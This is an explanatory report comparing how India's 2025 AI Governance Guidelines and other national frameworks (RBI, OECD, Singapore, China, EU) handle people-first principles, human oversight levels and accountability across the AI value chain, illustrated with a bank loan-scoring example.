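# People-First and Value-Chain Accountability Principles in National AI Governance Frameworks

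## National AI frameworks and the actors they name

A national AI governance framework is one or more documents in which a government sets out how it expects people and organisations to develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Over roughly the past decade, governments have issued such frameworks as strategies, ethical principles, guidelines, ministerial decrees and acts of parliament. In them, governments often promise that people will keep control over AI systems and that somebody will answer for the harm those systems do. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, has a principle for each promise, called "People First" and "Accountability". How much these promises help a person harmed by an AI system depends on the legal force of the text and on whether it makes clear who owes what to whom.

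### Guidance, sector rules and statute

Guidance, or soft law, states what a government expects. A company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so, but a regulator may later turn the guidance into a rule, or a large buyer may copy it into contracts. Sector rules bind the firms in one industry. A regulator issues them under an existing statute, as a central bank does for lenders, and can inspect firms, penalise them and sometimes withdraw their licences. A statute binds everyone within its scope and can give individuals rights they can enforce in court. Lawyers call an AI statute "horizontal" when it applies across all industries.

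A rule might say that a person should review every loan application a computer recommends refusing, but its effect depends on where it appears. If it appears in guidance, a bank may decline to follow it. If a central bank includes it in a direction to lenders, supervisors can check the bank's files and punish it for failing to comply. If a parliament enacts it as an individual right, refused applicants can complain themselves.

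Most countries combine several forms of AI governance. In an annex to the Guidelines, the Indian committee surveyed other jurisdictions as they stood in November 2025. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act applies across sectors, sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest requirements on high-risk uses. South Korea has a Basic Act with administrative fines. The United Kingdom has a short list of principles and leaves existing regulators to apply them, while Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and on testing tools that firms can run themselves. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter of 2020 covers only the public sector. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, sets up a strategy centre but imposes very little on the firms that build or use AI, because the guidelines for companies remain non-binding.

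The broadest evidence on how many countries rely on soft law alone comes from the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which covers government frameworks in 135 countries, with data that end on 30 September 2025. The Index found that 31 countries, or 23 per cent, had no adopted framework in any of the 17 policy areas assessed. Most of the 98 countries it classes as the Global South have only soft law. The Index also scored each country's coverage of each policy area as a separate case. Among cases with a framework in place, 78 per cent were non-binding in the Global South, against 42 per cent in the Global North. Because these percentages count policy areas rather than countries, a single country may contribute both binding and non-binding cases, for example if it has a binding data protection law that covers human oversight but only a strategy paper on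 everything else. Most recent frameworks are also non-binding. The Index's summary gives the figure as 164 of 215 and its main text as 150 of 197, both of which are 76 per cent.

Much of the gap in enforceable coverage between the Global North and South comes from EU legislation. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which coverage became enforceable after their first edition in 2024. Countries in the Global North account for 67 of them. The EU's AI Act and other EU regulations account for 51 of the 76, and the researchers credited these laws separately to each of the 21 member states in the sample. Countries outside the EU have also adopted binding rules. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection proclamation lets a person ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision and contest the result. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal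 to a regulator or a court. Peru adopted a decree in September 2025 that subjects AI systems to human review.

The Index found that 53 per cent of the countries, about 72, had a framework that dealt with human oversight, but it found government initiatives on the subject in only about 35. About 58 had a framework that dealt with redress, meaning some way for a person to complain and obtain a remedy, and the Index found government initiatives on it in about 33.

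### India's AI Governance Guidelines

Adams and colleagues ranked India 46th, with 41.77 points out of 100. Their data stop five weeks before the Indian government released its Guidelines, so the score reflects the earlier patchwork of laws and policies.

Work on the Guidelines began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A sub-committee of that group wrote a draft report, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published for comment in January 2025. The ministry received more than 2,500 submissions, and in July 2025 it appointed a committee to review them and write the final text. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. The other members were mostly officials and policy advisers, along with a partner in a law firm, a co-founder of the technology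 foundation iSPIRT and a researcher listed in the government's announcement as working at Microsoft. No member was listed as representing a consumer body or a trade union, which would usually speak for people affected by automated decisions.

The Press Information Bureau announced the launch of India's AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, in *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Three months later, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the bureau's backgrounder *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) described them as "releasing" at the summit. News outlets repeated this. Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Governance Guidelines to Foster Safe, Trusted Innovation* (2026), published the same day as the backgrounder, reported that India had released new guidelines, but these were the November framework. The backgrounder also rewords some of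 the principles, including People First, so the November text is the one to quote.

That text has four parts. Part 1 states seven principles, which the committee calls sutras. Part 2 discusses the issues and makes recommendations under six headings: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, and Part 4 gives practical advice to industry and to regulators. The committee took the sutras from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published in August 2025, and adapted them to apply in every sector. In one line each, they are:

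1. Trust is the Foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption will stall.
2. People First: AI should serve and empower people, who oversee it and keep final control as far as possible.
3. Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: AI should promote inclusion and avoid discrimination.
5. Accountability: developers and deployers stay visible and answer according to their function, the risk and the care due from them.
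6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should receive explanations they can follow, so far as the technology allows.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

The Guidelines do not bind companies by themselves. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025 that the Guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, that they rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and that India needs no horizontal AI law "at this stage". This conflicts with the headline, because a document without statutory force cannot prohibit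 anything. Any legal ban on deploying a dangerous system would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Information Technology Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act or a regulator's own rules.

The committee's vocabulary can mislead in the same way. Its recommendations use verbs such as "mandate" (for complaints procedures) and "require" (for human oversight in sensitive sectors), but these are proposals for what the government might one day impose. For now the committee prefers voluntary measures, which it defines as those that are not legally enforceable. It expects sector regulators to turn some of them into mandatory minimum standards as the industry matures, and it lists new laws among the action plan's long-term items. It also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing unless the regulators consider them necessary. Meanwhile, the government has continued to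 make binding rules on particular problems through the ordinary process. The February backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau lists 2026 amendments to the rules under the Information Technology Act that speed up the removal of harmful AI-generated content.

### Developers, deployers, users and affected persons

Suppose firm A trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. Firm B, a software company, uses the model to build a tool that reads loan applications and returns a score and a recommendation for each. A bank buys the tool and uses it in its lending process. A loan officer opens an application, sees a recommendation to refuse, and confirms it. The applicant receives a letter of refusal.

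A developer builds or trains an AI model or system. Firms A and B are both developers, since one made the model and the other made the tool. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity, here the bank. The user is the person who operates the system, here the loan officer, and the affected person is the person the decision is about, here the applicant.

| Party | What it does | Role | Other words that may describe it |
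|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Trains the general model | Developer | Provider, supplier |
| Firm B | Builds the loan tool on the model | Developer | Provider; customer or user of firm A's model |
| Bank | Makes the tool part of its lending | Deployer | Customer or user of firm B's tool |
| Loan officer | Reads the recommendation and acts on it | User | Employee, operator, end-user |
| Applicant | Receives the refusal | Affected person | Customer or user of the bank; data principal |

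The roles can shift: if the bank retrains firm B's tool on its own lending records, it takes on some of a developer's work, and firm B may no longer know how the tool behaves. The Indian committee describes the AI value chain as developers, deployers and users who work at different layers (data centre, model, application) and perform changing functions such as training, customisation and distribution. It concedes in the Guidelines that regulators do not fully understand the relationships among these actors.

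The committee nevertheless leaves the roles undefined. Its glossary has 28 entries, including graphics processors and federated learning, but none for developer, deployer, user or affected person. The meaning of "user" changes with context. In discussions of systems that respond to user prompts, it means the person typing. When the committee discusses firms that train models on personal data without user consent, it means the person whose data the firms took, who may never have touched the model. The passages on liability include the "end-user" among the entities that should carry obligations in proportion to their function. The committee's examples of these obligations include transparency reports and complaints procedures, which a company could provide but an individual end-user, such as a loan officer, probably could not.

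Who counts as a user matters most for the sixth sutra, which promises users explanations. If the user is the loan officer, the bank keeps the promise by giving its own staff a readable account of the score, and the applicant learns nothing. If the user is the bank, firm B keeps it with a technical manual. The refused applicant gets an explanation only if "user" includes the bank's customers. The committee's wording on complaints is better, because it wants deploying organisations to make it easy for "individuals" to report harm, and an applicant is plainly an individual. But the committee's list of actors has no separate category for affected people. The fifth sutra names developers and deployers but not users, so it is unclear how far the loan officer is accountable.

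Other jurisdictions define the roles differently. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly what the Indian committee calls a developer. The European Commission's first draft of that law, in 2021, used "user" for what is now the deployer, and its definition included companies and public authorities. Under that draft, the bank would have been the user and the loan officer its employee. Someone reading commentary from those years alongside the Indian text could easily assign a duty to the wrong party. Sometimes one person also fills two roles. Adams and colleagues describe Uruguay's Law 20.396 of 2025, which entitles people who work through digital platforms to a written explanation of automated decisions about their working conditions, suspension or dismissal. A courier on such a platform operates the system every day and is also ranked by it.

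Existing Indian law gives little help in sorting actors into these roles. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and uses categories such as "intermediary" and "publisher". An intermediary is, broadly, anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else, or provides a service with respect to that record. The term covers telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafés. The drafters had no reason to consider whether it would cover firm B, whose tool produces a new assessment of the applicant instead of passing on someone else's message. The committee wants the government to amend the Act to define the developer, the deployer and the user and state how the law treats each of them.

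## What the people-first principle says

The Indian committee promises "humans" control over AI in its second sutra, People First, but does not specify which humans. The burden falls on different people in each of the sutra's four sentences.

### The Indian wording, clause by clause

The committee says governance frameworks should be human-centric, an instruction to the ministries and regulators that write them. It explains that AI systems should "empower individuals" and reflect the values of the people they serve, which is a task for developers and deployers. The committee gives no measure of empowerment, so almost any useful product would qualify. Firm B's loan tool arguably empowers the loan officer, who gets through more applications in a day, but it does little for an applicant whom the bank refuses.

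The reference to values is harder to apply. Firm B built its tool for the bank to use on borrowers, but the bank and a borrower may disagree about whether a payment missed during a family illness should count against the borrower. The closest practical measure in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* is a recommendation to encourage locally relevant datasets so that models represent Indian cultures better. Better data might help a model assess applicants accurately, but it would not settle whose values the tool should reflect.

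The committee wants humans to have the final say over AI systems "as far as possible". Control over a system is different from control over a decision. A bank that can switch off firm B's tool at any time has final control over the system, even if no employee ever looks at a refusal. In a later passage on loss of control, the committee comes closer to individual decisions by recommending human checks at critical decision points, "where appropriate", so that people can review or override an output before it causes harm. For AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little step-by-step instruction, it wants the same checks without that qualifier. Human oversight is not among the six actions for industry listed in Part 4.

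"As far as possible" could refer to what is technically possible or to what a firm finds practical and affordable. In the sixth sutra, on explanations, the committee used the narrower phrase "to the extent technically feasible", so the looser wording gives firms more room. The committee's one example of the limit is high-speed algorithmic trading, where it considers direct human oversight ineffective because the systems act too fast. It suggests circuit breakers (automatic halts), automated checks and built-in constraints instead. A lender with 50,000 applications a day might argue that its staff cannot read them all either, but it could hire more staff. The committee does not specify whether cost is a good enough reason, who decides, or whether the firm must record its reasoning, so in practice the deployer would decide for itself unless a sector regulator stepped in.

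The same sentence of the sutra continues with a firmer claim, that "human oversight is essential to maintain accountability". This is hard to reconcile with the first half. If accountability requires oversight, and nobody can oversee each trade, then nobody can properly answer for high-speed trading. The sentence makes sense only if oversight includes supervision from a distance, such as a manager setting trading limits in advance and studying the logs afterwards. The committee wants oversight so that somebody is answerable, which is different from giving a loan applicant a claim to have a person consider her case. A bank could argue that it had met this clause by naming a manager who approves the scoring tool once a year, or by pointing to the loan officer who confirmed the refusal, even if the officer had no means of checking the score.

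In the last sentence, the committee adds human capacity development, ethical safeguards, trust and safety. Capacity development is mostly a job for government. The committee observes that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or oversee their use, and it recommends training for civil servants, regulators, police and prosecutors, as well as public awareness campaigns. Existing programmes support more than 500 PhD fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These programmes should produce more AI specialists, but none of the committee's four recommendations on capacity specifically mentions the bank or hospital staff who would oversee AI systems.

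Later restatements have both weakened and strengthened the promise. In its backgrounder of 15 February 2026, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government promised "meaningful control" instead of final control, "wherever possible", and dropped the link to accountability. Meaningful control could be a weaker standard, since a person may influence a decision without having the last word. Four days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke at the AI Impact Summit. In *PM Narendra Modi’s Human-Centric AI Odyssey* (2026), the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reported that he had treated human oversight as "non-negotiable". The law firm JSA (2025), in a note for clients, read the sutra as requiring a human check at critical decision points. A cautious company may be wise to follow JSA's reading, but the sutra itself is weaker.

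### The Reserve Bank's version

According to a summary on the website Creative First, the committee's January 2025 draft did not have a People First principle but one called "Human-centred values & 'do not harm'". Under it, AI systems should be subject to human oversight, respect the rule of law and minimise adverse outcomes for society. *AI Governance Guidelines*, an article on the legal news service Mondaq, traced the draft's recommendations largely to the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final text has no principle with the earlier name, but the Press Information Bureau reported that at the launch the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, still gave "Do No Harm" as the idea that defined the framework.

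The replacement came from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. In December 2024 the RBI announced a committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI). The committee had eight members and was chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its August 2025 report contained seven sutras and 26 recommendations. Four of its members (Debjani Ghosh, Balaraman Ravindran, Abhishek Singh and Rahul Matthan) also sat on the national committee that adapted the sutras.

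Under the RBI's version of People First, AI should support human decision-making but "defer to human judgment and citizen interest". Humans have final authority and should be able to override AI, especially to benefit society and protect human safety. Citizens should know when content comes from AI and when they are dealing with an AI system.

The national committee kept the title and the general idea of human control but changed most of the rest. It replaced authority with control and added "as far as possible". It moved the power to override from the principle to the later passage on loss of control, which qualifies it with "where appropriate". It removed the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and added references to values, accountability and human capacity.

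The loss of disclosure probably matters most to the applicant. In its sixth sutra, the national committee asks for explanations and disclosures about how a system works. But an applicant who does not know that software scored her application has no reason to ask how it works and is less likely to complain about it.

Even the RBI version gives the refused applicant no power to override the AI. It gives that power to "humans" in general, which in a bank means the staff the bank authorizes. The report also recommends that banks explicitly tell customers whenever they are interacting with AI, let them switch to a human representative, and give them a way to complain about AI decisions. The applicant could therefore reach a person by phone, but whether that person could reopen the refusal would depend on the bank's internal rules.

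The RBI committee's recommendations were also less absolute than its principle. The committee would let a lender use autonomous AI for some routine or low-risk tasks, but considers human oversight critical for medium- and high-risk ones. This exception depends on a risk classification that the lender's board must approve and a supervisor can inspect, whereas the national text's "as far as possible" is not tied to any such procedure.

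The RBI committee addressed "regulated entities", meaning banks and other financial firms that already answer to the central bank, while the national committee addressed everyone who develops or deploys AI in India. The RBI committee could reasonably ask its audience for a board-approved AI policy and a list of all their AI systems, updated twice a year and ready for inspection. Both reports consist of recommendations, but the RBI has power over every firm its committee addressed and could adopt that committee's recommendations. The national committee acknowledged that no single regulator covers emerging technologies.

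The neighbouring accountability principle changed in a similar way. In the RBI version, the entity that deploys AI remains fully accountable for the outcome, however automated the system is, and cannot pass that responsibility to a model. The national committee assigns accountability by function, risk and due diligence. If no human controlled a loan decision, the RBI committee would hold the bank responsible, while the national committee would assign responsibility according to what each firm in the chain did.

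Some loosening was probably unavoidable, because one sentence now had to cover trading systems, crop advice and hospital software. The national committee explained its edits only in general terms, saying the principles had to work across sectors, be neutral between technologies and match its own recommendations. That does not explain why it dropped the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which works as well in a hospital or a shop as in a bank.

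### "Human-centric" in other frameworks

Governments use "human-centric" for three different promises. The first is that AI should improve people's lives. The second is that people direct AI systems and can stop them. The third is that individuals have a right to an explanation, a review or a way to opt out, even when the organisation would rather not provide one. A framework can deliver one of these without the others. An accurate loan tool could benefit many people by approving those whom banks used to turn away, while no human looks at any case. A bank could review every case by hand and still refuse to tell applicants why it rejected them.

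Statements by Indian officials mostly concern benefits. At the November launch, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, described human centricity as ensuring that AI serves humanity and improves people's lives while addressing potential harms, according to the Press Information Bureau.

All three promises appear in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). G20 leaders welcomed it soon after its adoption, and governments revised it in 2024. Its first principle concerns good outcomes for people and the planet. The second covers human rights, dignity and individual autonomy, including the capacity for human agency and oversight. Under the third, those who run AI systems should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. A safety clause, strengthened in 2024, covers the ability to override, repair or shut down a system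 that risks causing undue harm. The OECD also uses qualifiers, such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible and useful". But it defines stakeholders to include anyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, so it covers the loan applicant, whom the Indian committee's list of actors leaves out.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework also include human-centricity among their principles. Both are voluntary, so neither gives individuals an enforceable right. The Singaporean testing tools that the Indian committee lists, Veritas and AI Verify, can show whether a system treats people well in general, but they give individuals no way to object to how it treated them.

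Chinese authorities issued two relevant documents in May 2026. In the first, on 8 May, three government bodies, including the internet regulator, published a set of opinions on AI agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that it may make alone. Even for the last group, the user keeps the right to know and the ultimate authority to decide. This is more specific than the Indian text because it identifies the user as the person who holds control. In the loan example, however, the user is the loan officer, so the clause gives the applicant nothing.

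The second document, published on 19 May, is a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. According to *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), it holds that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". People should keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages, so that AI does not excessively replace human decisions. Service providers should also guarantee a right to opt out, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). European standards bodies and the European Commission fund SESEC to follow Chinese standards.

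An opt-out right sounds stronger than anything in the Indian sutra, but the guideline is a reference document that creates no new rules and builds on existing law, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. The SESEC article also interprets the guideline as ranking national interest and social order above individual well-being, although human well-being comes first in the official list of nine principles. On this reading, the "people" at the centre of the guideline are mainly the public as a whole, and an individual's claim could give way when it conflicts with social order. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the ethics review rules that ten Chinese government departments issued in April 2026 also combine human well-being with fairness and controllability.

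| Text | Benefit to people | Human control | Individual rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI committee, 2025 | Citizens' interest and human safety | Final authority, with power to override | Notice of AI use, a human representative on request, a way to complain |
| Indian Guidelines, 2025 | AI that empowers individuals | Final control "as far as possible" | None in the sutra; complaints procedures in a later recommendation |
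| OECD, as revised in 2024 | Good outcomes for people and the planet | Oversight, and power to override harmful systems | Human rights, and information for challenging an output |
| China, AI agents, 2026 | Public welfare | Users keep the ultimate decision | The user's right to know |
| China, AI applications, 2026 | Well-being of humanity | Human judgment and intervention at key stages | A right to opt out |

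None of these texts is a statute, so the last column lists what their drafters think people should have. The Indian committee says the government may introduce further rights if existing laws cannot deal with new risks to individuals. Its example is data portability, which would let people move their data from one company to another but would not help them contest a decision.

### When innovation and people conflict

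The third sutra, Innovation over Restraint, puts responsible innovation ahead of caution only "all other things being equal". Read strictly, this is a tie-breaker. If human review of loan refusals would prevent wrongful ones, systems with and without review are not equal, so the sutra gives no reason to drop the review.

Regulators rarely know in advance how much harm a review would prevent. If they treat unproven harm as no harm, the options look equal and they would favour innovation. Some of the committee's other advice points towards this approach. The committee wants regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and it calls for a risk framework built on evidence of harm in India. Much of that evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents, which the committee listed for launch in the medium term. Companies would therefore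 deploy many systems before the evidence for restraining them existed.

Others also tend to leave out the committee's condition when they summarise the sutra. One key takeaway in the government's February backgrounder is that the Guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint, while "responsible" and "all other things being equal" appear only further down.

Small loans show how the conflict could arise in practice. The RBI committee classes credit underwriting, the decision whether to lend, as a high-risk use of AI because errors can seriously harm customers. But it also suggests lighter compliance requirements for AI-driven lending to people without a credit history, for instance on loans under 100,000 rupees. It argues that the current requirements for model validation and supervision discourage lenders from serving these borrowers. Lenders would still have to be able to explain decisions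 well enough to rule out discrimination, and regulators would still have to guard against predatory lending and hidden charges.

The committee has a reasonable case, since a first-time borrower whom no bank will consider gains little from strict rules on how banks would assess her. But under this proposal, the borrowers with the least money and experience would face the systems with the lightest checks. Both sides can claim to put people first, because supporters of lighter rules emphasize benefits to people while opponents emphasize control and rights. The sutra does not settle the dispute because the national committee never ranked benefits, control and rights.

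The RBI committee recorded objections to this approach from two sides. Advocates of minimal regulation argue that a freer environment produces better financial services, while others worry that autonomous systems will make decisions nobody can explain. The committee sided partly with the second group and concluded that only an appropriate framework can mitigate the significant risks of AI.

Both committees say that innovation and protection largely do not conflict. The national committee describes them as "two seemingly competing but in fact complementary interests", yet its stated goal is to strike the right balance between them, which makes sense only if more of one can sometimes mean less of the other. In reply to concerns about high-risk systems, the Press Information Bureau (2025) called the approach risk-based and proportional. This approach calls for regulators to weigh the two aims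 but does not specify how much weight to give each.

The better argument for complementarity is about trust. The RBI committee holds that people will not adopt technology they distrust, so a firm that protects people also helps its own business. This is plausible for a payment app that customers can delete. It is weaker for firm B's loan tool, because the bank, not the applicant, chooses the tool. Her distrust can affect the bank only if she knows the tool exists and can take her business elsewhere. Under the RBI committee's disclosure rule, she would have known about the tool, but the national committee left that rule out of People First.

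## How much human involvement a framework asks for

A person can keep control of an AI system by approving each of its outputs, by watching it work and stepping in, or by setting its limits before it starts. Governments usually describe these as three levels of human involvement. The Indian committee's phrase "final control" could cover any of them, but a refused loan applicant would be in a different position under each.

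### In, on and out of the loop

Firm B's loan tool could run at any of the three levels. With a human in the loop, the tool scores an application, and the loan officer sees the score, the recommendation and, if firm B built the tool well, the facts behind them. The bank sends no letter until the officer confirms, so the officer can stop any refusal before it reaches the applicant. The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, from the country's data protection regulator, the PDPC, defines this level strictly. No decision takes effect unless the human actively approves it, and the AI must supply enough information for an informed choice, such as the factors it used and the weight of each. An officer who sees only the word "refuse" and a button to confirm it does not meet this definition.

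With a human on the loop, the tool sends the letters itself. A supervisor watches figures such as the daily refusal rate and is alerted when something looks odd. The supervisor can pause the tool, change the cut-off score or take over a case, but will usually learn of a wrongful refusal later than the applicant does, if at all. The PDPC illustrates this level with satellite navigation, where the driver can change the route during the trip, though this example is milder than most because the driver is still steering.

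With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews individual outputs or can override them before they take effect. The PDPC's examples are a shop's product recommendations and an airline's software for forecasting demand and adjusting schedules. People can still study samples afterwards, retrain the model or withdraw it.

| Level | What the human sees | When | What the human can stop | If the human does nothing |
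|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Each recommendation, ideally with reasons | Before it takes effect | Any single output | No decision takes effect |
| On the loop | Running figures, alerts, some cases | While the system acts, or soon after | The system, and any case caught in time | The system carries on |
| Out of the loop | Periodic reviews, if any | Afterwards | Future use of the system | The system carries on |

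The last column matters most when a bank is short of staff. If there are too few officers, a system with a human in the loop builds up a queue of applications, which managers will notice, while a system with a human on the loop issues refusals that nobody checks, which are easy to miss.

Usage of the labels in the table varies. The PDPC calls the middle level "over the loop", while some recent researchers use that phrase for people who set a system's goals and constraints. The glossary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* defines "human in the loop" as the use of human expertise in training and deployment to improve performance and reliability. A firm that hires people to label training data would meet that definition even if nobody approved an output. The Indian committee uses the term in its ordinary sense in the passage on loss of control. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić,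 2025) adds a category, "human in command", for people who hold ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. This category is probably the closest match to "final control" in the Indian sutra.

One product can also have different levels of human involvement for different tasks. Suade Labs, a company in the PDPC's case studies, sells software that helps financial institutions comply with regulation. It keeps a human in the loop for the software's suggestions, because reading them takes legal knowledge and a wrong one could be expensive. For tuning the model, it prefers a human-over-the-loop approach, because some customers would rather have false alarms than missed problems and others prefer the reverse.

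### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC advises an organisation to start with its commercial reason for using AI, weigh that against the risks, and then choose a level of human involvement. It offers a four-cell matrix that sorts decisions by how likely they are to harm the individual or organisation concerned and how severe the harm would be. The PDPC does not assign a level to each cell, and it works through only one example, an online shop that recommends food products. A poor recommendation does little harm because the shopper decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop whether poor recommendations are rare or common.

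The same reasoning covers a film recommender. It will often suggest a film the viewer dislikes, but the viewer loses only a few seconds. The answer could change if the viewers are children, because the Indian committee warns that recommendation engines can harm them by putting engagement ahead of their well-being. That harm builds up over months and does not show in any single suggestion, so a firm that scores one recommendation at a time would place the system in the wrong cell. The PDPC does note that some risks appear only at the level of a group, such as when many investors follow the same stock-picking software.

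For the loan tool, severity is high if the applicant needs the money for a home or a hospital bill. Probability depends on how often the tool is wrong, which the bank would have to measure, and is likely to be higher for borrowers with a thin credit record. Both point to a human in the loop. But the PDPC leaves the definition of harm to each sector and organisation, so a bank could call a refusal mild because the applicant can try another lender. The bank could also cite another factor on the PDPC's list, whether the harm is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, since it can undo a refusal later if the applicant knows how to complain.

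A grid controller, software that continuously balances electricity supply against demand, belongs in the cell for high severity and low probability. No engineer can approve an adjustment every few seconds, so a human in the loop is impractical even though severity alone would suggest one. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC recommends that a person should be able to take over, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system should shut down safely where human control is impossible. This amounts to a human on the loop. However, an electricity grid cannot be shut off harmlessly, because a power cut is one of the harms to avoid, so the operator would also need a simpler control system to fall back on.

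| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | Grid controller: on the loop, with manual takeover | Loan tool, for borrowers with thin records: in the loop |
| **Low severity** | Shop with accurate recommendations: out of the loop | Film recommender for adults: out of the loop |

Feasibility can outweigh both axes. The PDPC considers a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute and decided to leave humans out of the loop. It reasoned that people could not work at that volume and that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. The reasons the PDPC reports concern customers and safety, not drivers' earnings, although the allocations determine which driver gets the paid work. An organisation that counts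 harm only to its customers will tend to choose less human involvement than one that also counts harm to others.

Banks have used the matrix too. The trade publication Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank considered it for an anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest the same level for detecting financial fraud. Their scale is stricter than the PDPC's at the low-risk end because it has no category for systems that run unwatched. They want a human in the loop for medium and high risk and on the loop for low risk. They acknowledge that human review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in emergency medicine.

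### Critical decision points and automatic limits in India

The Indian committee has neither a matrix nor a list of uses, and does not define what makes a decision point critical enough to need a human check. The risk classification it wants the government to develop could eventually do so. Until then, the clearest guide is its recommendation to require human oversight especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure, which would cover the grid controller. Support for human review of the loan tool is weaker, because the committee names finance as a sector where high-risk applications may need safeguards beyond the basic voluntary ones but does not say that human review should be among them.

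Even in a simple loan process, it is unclear which point is critical. It could be when one applicant is refused, or when a manager sets the cut-off score, because that choice affects thousands of people at once.

The committee accepts several automatic safeguards for high-speed trading. A circuit breaker halts activity when a number crosses a set limit. India's stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when a main index moves by 10, 15 or 20 per cent. An automated check tests each order before it goes out and might reject any above a certain size. A system-level constraint makes some actions impossible, for instance by giving the trading program access to only part of the firm's money. For critical sectors, the committee adds regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols, and it accepts interventions "whether human or otherwise".

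Whether these safeguards still amount to human control depends on what control means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. The second, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands it and can bear moral responsibility for what it does.

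A circuit breaker can satisfy the second condition fairly easily, because a head of a trading desk who chose the limit, knows how the program trades and studies the logs can answer for it. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy. If the head of the desk becomes more worried about losses and lowers the limit, the program stops sooner, so it tracks that one reason. But she presumably also wants the firm not to mislead other traders, and a loss limit would never stop a program that made money by placing and cancelling deceptive orders.

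Automatic limits are therefore a real but narrow form of human control. They suit trading, where a single order rarely decides anything about a particular person and a halt gives people time to check what happened. They would do much less for loans. If the bank set a circuit breaker to stop the tool whenever the refusal rate jumped, a tool that had always wrongly refused seasonal workers at a steady rate would never trigger it. Loans also don't require the same speed. A trade loses its point within a fraction of a second, but an application can wait until the next day for an officer to read it.

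### What the EU and South Korea require

In the European Union, legislators rather than firms decide which uses need oversight. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including the evaluation of people's creditworthiness and the safety components of electricity supply. Firm B's tool and the grid controller would therefore normally count as high-risk, while an ordinary film recommender would not. Algorithmic trading, the Indian committee's example, is not on the list.

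Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act leaves it to the deployer to appoint competent people. Article 14(4) then lists what those people must be able to do. For a loan officer, the list would work out as follows:

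1. Understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies. The officer should know, for example, that firm B trained the tool mostly on salaried borrowers and that it may misjudge irregular incomes.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers in particular.
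3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants, and the officer has to know which.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

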